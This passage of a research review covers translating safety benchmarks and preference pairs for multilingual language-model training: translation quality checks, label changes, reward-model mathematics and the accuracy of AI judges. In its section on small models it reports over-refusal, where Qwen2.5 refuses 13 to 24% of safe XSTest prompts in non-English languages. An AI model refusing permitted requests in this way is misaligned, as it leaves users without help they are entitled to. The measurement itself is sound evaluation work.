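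### A direct test of safety labels

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (October 2026), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver tried to measure changes to the labels themselves. They translated 2,113 English items into 11 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Polish and Thai. Of these, 1,213 came from four safety tests. StrongREJECT contains plainly harmful requests, JBB-Behaviors and XSTest mix harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, and WildJailbreak includes requests wrapped in elaborate scenarios. The other items were mathematics problems and real conversations from the WildChat collection.

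"Reasoning-guided" refers to how the team chose its translator. A reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of instructions, and the team tried each with five translation models on 70 items in Thai. To pass the automatic checks, a translation had to have the correct file format, keep all the original messages and numbers, and show no signs of refusal. The team chose GPT-5-mini with instructions to make prompts neither safer nor more harmful. It passed on 68 of the 70 items, at a projected cost of $97 for the whole collection. GPT-5.1 passed on all 70 but would have cost $145. With the same instructions, GPT-4o failed on five, in some cases because its output resembled a refusal.

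The full run had more failures. For WildChat and WildJailbreak, the two sources with detailed records, 978 of 6,820 translations failed the format checks. GPT-4o then retranslated the failed items from the original English under stricter instructions. The first pass recovered 392, and after later passes only four were still missing. Discarding the failures would have lost 14% of these items.

To test the labels, the team had the model Gemma 3 12B classify every safety prompt as harmful or benign in English and in each translation, showing it one version at a time. Its classification of the translation matched that of the English source in 92.6% of cases, ranging from about 91% to 94% across languages. Of the prompts it classified as harmful in English, it classified 6.7% as benign after translation.

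The 6.7% of harmful prompts that changed to benign after translation may include the judge's errors, so the figure doesn't show how often translation made a harmful prompt harmless. The judge matched the datasets' own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, which involved no translation. If it wrongly labels the English question about killing a frozen program harmful, then correctly labels a perfect Thai translation benign, the result counts as a change from harmful to benign even though the translator made no mistake.

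Because there are only two possible labels, whenever the judge's answers to the English and translated versions differed, one matched the dataset's label and the other did not. The judge's accuracy averaged about 86.7% on the translations, two points lower than in English, and its answers differed in 7.4% of cases. From these published figures, we can estimate that the judge was right only in English in about 4.7% of cases and only in the translation in about 2.7%. Mistranslation is a poor explanation for the second group.

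Al Sahili and colleagues read the two-point drop in accuracy between the groups as a rough indication of how much label change translation introduces. This estimate could be too high, because the judge may handle Bengali less well than English. It could also be too low, because a judge that relies mainly on the topic may give the old label to a prompt whose meaning has changed. To separate these possibilities, people would need to label the translations without seeing the English label.

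The labels differed more often on borderline items. They matched for 99.2% of StrongREJECT items but only 89.7% of JBB-Behaviors items and 90.2% of XSTest items. This pattern fits both explanations, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning of a borderline prompt, and a judge is also least consistent on such prompts.

But when the same judge saw each translation beside its source, it rated 99.6% of all the translations as preserving the intent or the mathematical content, and only 0.3% of the safety and conversation items as softened. Seeing the source may lead a judge to read the intended meaning into a flawed translation. AI judges are also known to be lenient, so Al Sahili and colleagues use these ratings only to find suspicious items.

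The team also tested two small models on the translated prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate fell much less on the same prompts, from 81.5% to 75.1%. Most of Llama's decline probably comes from the model rather than the translation, because mistranslations that made many prompts harmless should have sharply lowered Qwen's refusal rate too. Qwen's main problem was over-refusal. It refused 6.4% of the safe XSTest prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

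The pattern was reversed on WildJailbreak in some languages. In Bengali, refusals rose from 28.9% to 56.7% for Llama and from 18.9% to 60.0% for Qwen. Al Sahili and colleagues suspect that the models were worse at following long role-play scenarios in Bengali, which would make them look safer than they are. The limit on response length also cut off more of the non-English answers, which lowered their harmfulness scores. It should have had little effect on refusals, since these usually come in the opening sentences.

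### What automatic scores miss

Format checks confirm that a translation exists, but not that it is in the right language. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 274 items, or 1.2% of those they audited, passed every format check even though the text to be tested was still in English. Most were short XSTest questions. A program that identifies languages can catch such cases with little effort, though it confuses closely related languages. In the WMT evaluation, one such program often labelled Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian.

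Quality estimation uses a model trained on human ratings to predict, from the source and the translation, the score a person would give. A developer can discard the lowest-scoring items or send them to a reviewer. Kocmi and colleagues tested how one such model, CometKiwi-XL, scores text left in English. Human translations scored 0.55 on average. The score fell to 0.38 when English replaced the first half of each passage and to 0.23 when the whole passage was in English. Translations that lacked their second half also scored 0.38, so the model detects large omissions too.

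An average can still hide these failures. XSTest had by far the most untranslated prompts in Al Sahili and colleagues' collection, yet its mean quality score of 0.86 tied for the highest of any source. The same score also indicates different quality in different languages, so a single cut-off would discard too much in some languages and too little in others. Yukhymenko and colleagues add that the models that produce such scores struggle with long texts and can't detect whether a question still fits its answers.

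A quality score usually ignores the target language too, so it can reward a good translation into the wrong language. In the English-to-Egyptian-Arabic task, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic metrics, some of which also compare the output with a human translation. Human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, against 78.5 for the human translation, probably because systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had also used automatic metrics as a training signal, which may explain why it ranked first on automatic metrics in nearly every language pair but lower in human evaluation. Developers who choose translations by one metric need a different method to check them.

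Embedding similarity compares meaning without predicting a rating. A model such as LaBSE turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers, u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Texts with closely related meanings score near 1. Al Sahili and colleagues obtained averages of 0.84 to 0.92 for their seven sources. The method is good at finding a translation that belongs to a different item or has lost most of its content. It is weaker on small changes, such as the difference between "desserts with nuts" and "desserts without nuts", because one vector summarizes the whole text and the subject is nearly the same. An untranslated copy of the source gets a perfect score.

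Back-translation turns the translated text back into English so that developers can compare it with the original. Al Sahili and colleagues used NLLB for this step because a different kind of model is less likely to repeat the first translator's mistakes. They measured the overlap in letter and word sequences with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100. Average scores ranged from 56.1 for WildChat to 70.6 for JBB-Behaviors. Low scores are hard to interpret because correct paraphrases and back-translation errors also lower them. When the team compared the two English texts by embedding similarity instead, every source averaged at least 0.92.

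Back-translation also hides some errors. German "du" and "Sie" both come back as "you", and Spanish "cansado" and "cansada" both come back as "tired". A word-for-word Spanish version of "break a leg" may puzzle a Spanish speaker but still come back as the correct English idiom. Back-translation is therefore more useful for detecting lost content, numbers and negations than for judging politeness, grammatical gender or idiom.

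### Ranking several translations

Besides checking for bad translations, a pipeline can generate several translations of the same text and use them to get a better one. Yukhymenko and colleagues compared ways of doing this. In the simplest, best-of-n, a model scores five of its own translations from 1 to 10, and the pipeline keeps the highest-scoring one. A second method prompts the model to merge the candidates into one improved version. In the third, T-RANK, the model ranks the candidates against one another over several rounds and then corrects the top-ranked one.

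T-RANK ranks the candidates over several rounds because models favour candidates in certain positions. Each candidate appears in every position once, so five candidates require five calls to write them, five to rank them and one for the final correction. In the Ukrainian rankings, the candidate shown second had an average rank of 2.06, whereas an unbiased average would be 3. Since every candidate is shown second once, this advantage should roughly even out, but the bias still adds noise to the choice.

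One of three candidate Ukrainian translations of an MMLU question about a long-lived species used "life cycle" instead of "lifespan." T-RANK selected a candidate with the correct word and also corrected a preposition. The merging method started from the same candidate but reintroduced the "life cycle" mistake in its final version.

The broader results are less favourable to T-RANK. The team scored translations from English into Ukrainian with COMET, an automatic metric that compares a translation with the source and a human reference. On one standard test, a single translation by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.827, best-of-n and merging both scored 0.843, and T-RANK scored 0.845. Asking the model to check its own translation lowered the score to 0.821, perhaps because the model invented errors when told to look for them. When all methods drew five candidates from one prompt, T-RANK scored below best-of-n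 on quality estimation in all eight languages.

Yukhymenko and colleagues argue that these metrics and their short test texts miss the errors that matter in exam questions. As further evidence, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare their Ukrainian MMLU with Global-MMLU. It rated the new version better for 62% of questions and the old one better for 14%, and the rest were ties. But Global-MMLU used Google Translate, and humans corrected only about a fifth of the text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ranking rather than from a better translator and shared context.

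Comparing candidates seems to help more generally. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidates two at a time and vote, which worked clearly better on the previous year's test data than scoring each candidate separately. Neither approach can recover a meaning that every candidate has lost. This is a real risk when all the candidates come from one model, which may misinterpret the source or avoid translating harmful text in every one.

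### What native reviewers add

A native speaker can notice the wrong dialect, an odd level of politeness or an insult that has lost its force in a translation. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is a safety benchmark built around such knowledge. A team with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers then translated them into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Nepali.

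The instructions address several of the errors listed above. Translators had to preserve the intent, tone and harmful framing of each prompt rather than translate it word for word or sanitize it. They had to flag any phrase they found untranslatable, keep the variety of forms, including commands, rhetorical questions and unfinished phrases, and use a formal or neutral register unless the context required another. When unsure, they left a note for the reviewers or suggested alternatives. If a prompt depended on a very local idiom, law or piece of satire, the team replaced it with a more local equivalent or left it out of that language's set.

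Bilingual reviewers then checked between 40 and 100 prompts per language for meaning, tone and plausibility. They replaced 28 of the 720 they read, or 3.9%. The rate ranged from 1 in 60 for Gujarati to 5 in 60 for Tamil, although samples this small can't show whether the languages really differ. If the 5,280 unread prompts had problems at the same rate, about 200 of them would be faulty. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that subtle shifts in meaning may persist. The default to a formal register may itself cause some of these shifts, since people often write to chatbots informally.

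Reviewers also make mistakes. A researcher who re-examined WMT's Serbian annotations found that annotators had left words that do not exist in Serbian unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. Some had marked every word as wrong only because a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Across the languages with more than one annotator, agreement ranged from a correlation of 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for Chinese. Clear rules and at least two independent readers per item make such problems easier to detect.

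The size of the sample limits what a review can show. Al Sahili and colleagues plan to have bilingual people compare 15 translations per language with their sources, 10 of them safety prompts, for 110 safety prompts in all. If translation changes the meaning of 2% of prompts, they should expect to find about two cases. A sample this size would be enough to expose a widespread failure, but 10 safety prompts per language are too few to estimate the rate in any one language. Scarce reviewers would be better used on borderline prompts and those on which the automatic checks disagree, provided that a separate random sample is used to estimate the overall error rate.

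## What translated preference pairs teach a model

Translation can distort what preference pairs teach in two ways. It can make labels wrong, which weakens the preferences the model learns, or reverses them if the errors follow a pattern. And when only one response in a pair is translated, the model can learn to treat translated text itself as better or worse.

### Wrong labels

If people prefer one kind of answer to another with probability p, a reward model fitted to their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula scores the preferred kind higher by log(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.95, the difference is 2.94.

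Now suppose translation reverses the label in a random share e of the pairs. The preferred kind then carries the "chosen" label with probability

p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term covers the pairs whose labels are unaffected. The second covers pairs where the annotator chose the less popular kind and the error flipped the label. With p = 0.95 and e = 0.07, p' is 0.8835 + 0.0035 = 0.887, and the learned lead falls to log(0.887 / 0.113) = 2.06.

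| Share of people who prefer the better answer | Lead with correct labels | Lead with 7% reversed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.14 | 18% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.06 | 30% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.46 | 46% |

The lead shrinks most when the preference is clear. Even if everyone agreed, it could not exceed log(0.93 / 0.07) = 2.59, so the model has trouble telling an answer that nearly everyone prefers from one that everyone prefers. The 7% is only an illustration, close to the 7.4% of safety prompts that an AI judge classified differently after translation in the study by Al Sahili and colleagues, though that figure included the judge's own mistakes.

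Random errors shrink the better answer's lead but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows this, giving p' − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2). Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would ideally pick the same answers as before. In reinforcement learning, smaller leads have much the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. More data helps because random errors average out.

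Systematic errors don't average out. If 5% of prompts contain a request such as "without nuts", and the translator drops "without" nine times out of ten, only 4.5% of all labels are wrong, fewer than in the random case. But for these prompts e is 0.9, so p' is 0.14 and the lead becomes −1.82. The model learns to prefer the answer that ignores the restriction, and more data from the same translator reinforces this preference. The dataset's average error rate would not reveal the problem.

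Long, detailed answers may also lose more quality in translation than short ones, because each extra sentence is another chance for a mistranslation. If annotators preferred the detailed answers for their accuracy, that preference will be less justified after translation.

### Translation as a cue

To separate the effect of translated style from that of content, let q be the quality of a response's content, and let t be 1 for a translated response and 0 for one written in the language. A term b then represents how much being translated adds to the score:

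P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(q_c − q_r + b(t_c − t_r))

If the same system translated both responses, t_c − t_r is zero and b drops out. The pairs then fit any value of b equally well, so they contain no information about whether speakers prefer natural text, and training on them doesn't change how the reward model scores naturalness. The cancellation is exact only if translation leaves equally strong traces in both responses, which may not be true when one is idiomatic and the other plain.

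If only one response is a translation and the two are equal in content, the translated response is chosen in a share a = σ(b) of the pairs. Solving for b gives

b = log(a / (1 − a))

At a = 0.8, b is 1.39, so a translated answer could be up to 1.39 points worse in content and still be at least as likely to win as to lose. DPO computes the score from the language model's probabilities, so a positive b makes the model itself more likely to write translated-sounding text, and a negative b makes it less likely.

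Equal content is hard to arrange. If the translated answers are better by an average of d points, the share of wins reflects roughly b + d, and the pairs alone aren't enough to separate b from d. This ambiguity affects the main experiments with mixed pairs, both those where the translated answer was usually rejected and those where it was always chosen.

### Translated answers as rejected responses

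Dang and colleagues suspected that relying on translated preferences had held back Okapi's models. In the pairs they built to steer a model away from translationese, the translated answer ranked below the directly written one 91% of the time. If the answers had been equal in content, the effect of translated wording alone would be a 9% chance of winning, or log-odds of about −2.3. But a more multilingual model wrote the direct answers, so the figure also includes any difference in content. A fairer comparison would have used translations of English answers written by that same model.

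The team trained Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages, on these pairs with DPO. The team also used the same prompts and reward model for RLOO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes two answers to each prompt and learns from the difference between their scores. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Aya model. The table gives average wins and losses over the 23 languages. The remaining comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement.

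| Training data | DPO: wins and losses | RLOO: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% and 40.6% | 46.4% and 38.9% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% and 39.1% | 54.4% and 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% and 37.1% | 54.0% and 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% and 39.0% | 53.4% and 37.0% |

Multilingual training clearly helped, but the results provide little evidence about translationese. RLOO, which achieved the best result (54.4%), trained the model on its own answers rather than on the translated responses. Only the DPO results could reflect the contrast between translated and direct answers. But with the largest dataset, DPO's margin was bigger in English (57.5% wins and 31.0% losses) than on average, although neither response in the English pairs was a translation.

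Rejecting translated answers is sensible because it gives b the sign a developer wants. The experiment shows that a model trained this way can improve, but not that steering it away from translationese caused the improvement, because Dang and colleagues did not train a version on pairs with both answers written directly in the language or measure translationese in the trained models' output.

### Translated answers as chosen responses

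Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* that a model usually gives better answers in English than in other languages, and that translation preserves most of the difference. Their method has a model answer the same prompt in several languages and translate its own answers. For a Spanish prompt, the answer translated from English is always chosen and the one written in Spanish rejected. For an English prompt, the answer written in English is chosen and one translated from another language is rejected.

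Nobody ranks the individual pairs, so outside English a is 1 and the formula for b has no finite solution. The labels don't limit how strongly the model should favour translated text, so the limit has to come from brief training and DPO's comparison with the starting model.

To check the labels, the team had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs per language. It agreed with the assigned order in 57% of Spanish and Italian pairs, 60% of French, 70% of German, 74% of Russian and 79% of Japanese. Agreement was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance in Spanish and Italian, where the model was already fairly good.

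Agreement is high in Russian and Japanese because Llama 3 8B often replied in the wrong language. GPT-4, which was told to require answers in the prompt's language, gave Llama's direct answers an average of 2.2 out of 10 in Russian and 0.8 in Japanese, compared with 7.8 and 7.9 for the translations from English. When the direct answer is in the wrong language, much of d comes from the difference in language. A model can learn a lot from that difference, regardless of what it learns about style.

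After two rounds of training on 1,000 prompts per language, Llama's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 14.7% to 22.2%. The gain was largest in Russian, from 7.8% to 19.3%, and smallest in Spanish, from 18.1% to 21.2%. Qwen2 7B seldom replied in the wrong language, but it still gained 2.7 points in German and between 5 and 6 points in Spanish, Russian and French. So the method did more than correct the reply language, at least as judged by GPT-4.

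Both models also improved in English, by 9.2 points for Llama and 10.5 for Qwen2, although the translated answer was the rejected one in English. Fine-tuning Llama only on its translated English answers, with no rejected responses, gave an average of 18.3% and lowered its English win rate by 3 points. The contrast with rejected answers therefore contributed to the gains beyond what imitation alone provided.

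### A critical re-run

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) object in *CM-Align* that always choosing the translated answer can bring translation errors and translationese into the preference data. Instead, they have the model write 30 answers to each prompt in each language. Their method takes the English answer most similar to the other English answers as a reference, then chooses the target-language answer closest to it in meaning and rejects the most distant. It compares final answers for mathematics and programs for code. GPT-4o translates the prompts, but no response is a translation.

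The team re-ran the language-imbalance method for comparison. It tested general instruction following with OMGEval, a multilingual version of an English prompt set. OMGEval's developers adapted the prompts to local contexts and had people check them. The table shows win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo, adjusted for answer length. The other languages are Chinese, Spanish, French, Russian, Bengali and German. Bengali and German were not in the training data.

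| Model | Test language | Before training | Translated answers chosen | CM-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | English | 64.1% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Average of six others | 28.6% | 11.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | English | 43.2% | 62.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Average of six others | 23.4% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 63.1% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Average of six others | 40.9% | 38.0% | 53.7% |

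All three models improved in English, where training pushed them away from translated text, and got worse on average in the other languages, where training pushed them towards it. A harmful b would produce this pattern, but some of the changes are too large for style to explain convincingly. Qwen2.5 fell from 17.8% to 4.0% in Spanish and rose from 22.2% to 52.2% in Chinese. The collapses are more likely due to poor translation by such small models, and Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the method depends heavily on how well the model translates.

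The results for Llama 3 8B conflict with those of the original study, which found gains in Spanish, Russian, German and French. The re-run used one round of training instead of two. It also adjusted win rates for answer length, which the original study did not do, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. In a later comparison by the method's developers, which started from a different Llama model, the method gained 3.3 points without a length adjustment and 1.6 points with one. Some of the original improvement may therefore have come from longer answers.

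The method had mixed results on other tasks. It lowered average accuracy in mathematics for all three models, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. In programming, it raised Qwen2.5's score from 46.5% to 55.0% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 29.4% to 16.1%. Before building the pairs, the original study had kept only mathematics problems that the model solved correctly in English. Zhang and colleagues ran the method without access to the correct answers, which would make its labels noisier.

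They also fine-tuned the models on mathematics solutions with correct answers that GPT-4o had translated from English. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 2.7 for Llama 3 8B, but fell by 1.3 for Qwen2.5 3B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines to translationese, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same translations helped the other two models.

### Reusing a reward model from another language

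Applying a reward model unchanged to answers in another language avoids the need for translated preference pairs. This works if the underlying model handles both languages well enough that the reward model scores answers in each by the same standard.

Wu and colleagues found a small advantage for this approach over translated training data in a test of summarization. Those reward models learned from ratings of single summaries as good or bad, so the result isn't a direct test of translated pairs. The team also tried the approach on chat, using pairs of human-ranked answers from the OpenAssistant project in English, Spanish and Russian. For some language combinations, human judges preferred the aligned model's answers to the unaligned model's in up to about 70% of cases.

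A reward model trained on a different language sometimes worked better than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that each reward model accidentally learns to favor certain words in its training language. A language model writing in that language can get high scores by using those words, while one writing in another language rarely produces them. As a test, they tried to predict the reward models' scores from word counts alone. The predictions explained slightly more of the variation when a reward model scored text in its own language (an R² of 0.65, against 0.63 for other languages), which weakly supports the idea.

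The same reasoning would apply to a reward model trained on translations. Even if the translator's overall style affects chosen and rejected answers equally, the model can learn to favor individual target-language words that the translator happens to use more in chosen answers.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets on safety and helpfulness, then used the translation model X-ALMA to make Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese versions. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. They tested the models on RewardBench, an English set of preference pairs that they also translated into the same four languages.

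| Test language | Llama: translated training data | Llama: English training data | Qwen: translated training data | Qwen: English training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The reward models trained on English were more accurate in every case, by 2.6 to 6.0 points, even though the test was a translation and so should, if anything, have favoured the models trained on translated text.

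The results differed greatly between tasks. Much of the English advantage in the averages came from the reasoning category, which includes mathematics and programming. In Chinese, the Llama model trained on English led by 26.7 points in that category. With reasoning excluded, the English-trained models still led in Spanish, Italian and Korean by 1.4 to 4.9 points, but trailed in Chinese by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the models trained on translations were 14.0 and 11.1 points more accurate. In the safety category, the English-trained models led in all eight comparisons, by at most 4.5 points.

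Hong and colleagues attribute the English advantage to how training changes the model's internal representations. They passed the same text in five languages through each reward model and measured how similar its representations of the five versions had become. Training on English changed this similarity least, and training on Korean changed it most. They argue that a reward model generalizes better when it keeps the distinctions the original model learned. But the target-language datasets differed from the English one in language and also in being translated. Pairs originally written in Korean might have changed the representations just as much, or might have produced a better reward model anyway.

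The advantage partly carried over to training a language model. Qwen2.5 7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts directly in each language, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the model on those pairs. In three languages, the English reward model worked better than the one trained on translations, and in Chinese they worked equally well. For a developer with only English preference data, these results favour keeping the data in English over translating it, at least for languages that the base model knows well.

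### Translating answers into English for scoring

Another option, similar to Okapi's, is to translate the answer into English before scoring it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, tested this using the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. They scored each answer by comparing the probabilities assigned to it by an English-aligned Llama 3 8B model and the model it was trained from, as in the DPO formula, and subtracting a penalty for length.

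The team tried several combinations of prompt and answer, and checked the resulting labels against GPT-4o's preferences on 100 pairs per language. The averages below leave out English, where all three versions of the DPO score are identical.

| Scoring method | Average agreement with GPT-4o in Spanish, Russian, German and French |
|---|---|
| English prompt, answer in its original language | 65% |
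| Prompt and answer both in the target language | 56% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 47% |
| Separate reward model trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena | 62% |

The method that worked best used an English prompt that also told the model which language to answer in. The scores stayed close to the English examples the model had learned its preferences from, and the answer kept its original wording. When the answers were translated, agreement was no better than chance.

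One round of training showed the same pattern. Labels based on the original answers with English prompts raised win rates by 3.2 to 5.5 points. Keeping everything in the target language raised them by up to 4.1 points in French but hardly at all in German. Labels based on translated answers made the model worse in every language except English.

Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the answers and made the scores unreliable. Even without serious mistranslation, the translator may have removed some of the worse answer's faults, as could also happen in Okapi's rankings, leaving a small difference between the two answers that noise could easily hide. However, the experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter model translating its own answers, and a much stronger translator and judge could do better.

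### Translating only the prompts

*CroCo* tests preference pairs in which only the prompts are translated. It translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and EuroLLM 9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model then wrote 64 answers to each prompt. A reward model built on a multilingual model but trained only on English preferences scored the answers. This reward model had picked the better response 88.2% of the time on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of reward models. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and the answer scoring nearest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. Earlier work in English had found that rejecting an answer at this level was more useful than rejecting the worst one.

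Translating the prompt before generating and comparing responses removes one source of wrong labels. If the translator turns "without nuts" into "with nuts", both responses answer the mistranslated request, and the reward model compares them as answers to that request. The resulting preference is correct for the mistranslated request, so the example is wasted but doesn't teach the model to ignore restrictions.

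Fine-tuning on translated answers from the original dataset did much worse than DPO. Fine-tuning on all the languages combined lowered Aya's score on a collection of language tests in every language, by up to 11.3 points in Italian. DPO never lowered a score by more than 1.3 points for either model. *CroCo* attributes this to the fact that preference training relies on the difference between two responses, which stays intact when both share the same noise, whereas fine-tuning teaches the model to copy a noisy answer.

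That explanation is consistent with the cancellation of b, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The fine-tuned models copied translated answers, while the DPO models learned from answers they had written themselves. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on their own highest-scoring answers, with no translated responses, Aya still got worse in every language, so fine-tuning itself caused some of the damage. EuroLLM generally lost less this way than with translated answers.

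The study also compared the translated prompts with the English originals. Each figure is the change in EuroLLM's score after DPO on pairs in one language.

| Test language | English prompts and answers | Translated prompts, answers in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |

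Translated prompts did better in four of the six languages, but the differences in German, French and Dutch were at most 0.4 points. On average, translated prompts led by about half a point, but without Italian, which had only three test datasets, English prompts led by 0.3 points. These results are therefore weak evidence for translating the prompts, although the tests mostly measure knowledge and comprehension and could miss improvements in how naturally the model writes.

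The language of the prompt mattered more when the two answers were in different languages. *CroCo*'s multilingual dataset could pair, for example, a chosen answer in French with a rejected one in German. Writing the prompt in the language of the chosen answer gave gains or ties in every language except Italian. Choosing the prompt's language at random or matching it to the rejected answer lowered most scores, by up to 4.7 points in French. A pair with a German prompt and a chosen answer in French rewards the model for replying in a language the user did not use.

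The harm that translated responses seem to cause may have another explanation. When EuroLLM learned from pairs of answers written by the Aya model, it gained at most 1.7 points on any language and often nothing, compared with up to 3.6 from its own answers. A translated English dataset also consists of text that the model being trained did not write, so it might work poorly for that reason even if the translations were perfectly natural.

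### Which tests were translated

Many of these studies used translated tests, which can favour models trained on similar translations. The risk is greatest when the test contains translated responses, because a reward model can benefit from translation artifacts that also appeared in its training data. If only the test prompts are translated, the models write their own answers, and the result depends more on whether the judge detects unnatural text.

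| Study | Main test | How the test reached other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | 200 open-ended prompts from the Dolly dataset | Machine translation, which professionals corrected in 5 of the 22 languages other than English |
| Yang and colleagues on language imbalance | X-AlpacaEval | A multilingual extension of English prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | OMGEval and a mathematics test | Local adaptation with human checks for OMGEval, and manual translation for mathematics |
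| Wu and colleagues | Summaries from Seahorse and chats from OpenAssistant | Existing multilingual collections with human ratings |
| Hong and colleagues | RewardBench | Translation of English preference pairs |
| Yang and colleagues on implicit rewards | X-AlpacaEval | A multilingual extension of English prompts |
| *CroCo* | EuroEval and m-ArenaHard 2.1 | A collection of 32 datasets, and a multilingual extension of an English test |

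In their study of language imbalance, Yang and colleagues recognized that a model trained on translated answers might exploit translationese in a test. They argued that the risk was small because their model translated its own answers, while other systems had translated the benchmarks, and because language models translate naturally. Neither argument is reassuring. Artetxe and colleagues showed experimentally that translated training data can help on a translated test even when the two are in different languages, and Yang and colleagues list artifacts in their model's translations among their method's limitations.

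Almost all the win rates came from AI judges. In *CroCo*, the Aya model trained with DPO beat its starting version in all seven main languages according to one judge, but its win rate was slightly below 50% in Danish and English according to another. Only Wu and colleagues asked people which of the final models' answers they preferred, and those evaluations did not include the models trained on translated preference data.

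## How reward models and AI judges score translated text

Developers use reward models and AI judges both to label preference pairs and to test the trained models, so a scorer that scores translated text incorrectly can introduce the same error into the training data and the test results. Scorers may be less accurate on translated pairs than on English ones, or they may give a response a higher score simply because it is translated.

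### Accuracy on translated preference pairs

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, made the first broad measurement of scoring accuracy outside English. They used RewardBench, the English test that Hong and colleagues also translated, which contains 2,985 preference pairs with human-checked labels. The team translated the pairs into 23 languages with Google Translate. They removed pairs that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and programming questions that translated badly. About 2,870 pairs remained in each language, half of them about mathematics and programming and a quarter about safety. A scorer gets a pair right if it prefers the response labelled as better, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

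The study compared AI judges, which it calls generative reward models, with separate reward models and DPO-trained models. When the test moved from English to other languages, the judges' performance fell by 3% on average and by 6% for the worst judge. For each of the other two types, it fell by more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst.

Some reward models were barely better than chance in particular languages. Tülu 2.5 13B was right on 75.2% of the Portuguese pairs but only 56.3% of the Hindi ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate judge in the study, ranged from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%) but less consistent, in that its verdicts on translated pairs matched its verdicts on the English originals less often.

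Among the ten best models, scores dropped by an average of 6.2 points in ordinary chat and 6.0 in safety, but only 2.3 in reasoning, probably because code and equations look much the same in every language. A developer choosing a reward model for Hindi conversation should therefore look at the chat score, since the overall average will be too optimistic.

Scores can drop because the scorer reads Hindi less well than English or because the Hindi translation is wrong. To see how much translation quality matters, Gureja and colleagues made a second version of the test with NLLB, a weaker translator. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher on Google's translations. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 81.2% with NLLB and 83.5% with Google. Bad translation evidently causes some of the drop, but the researchers had no human translations, so they couldn't measure how much of the remaining drop comes from Google's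 errors.

The team also asked native speakers to choose between the two responses in a sample of translated pairs. At first their choices matched the original labels for 84.1% of pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After the team filtered and refined the data, agreement rose to 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%.

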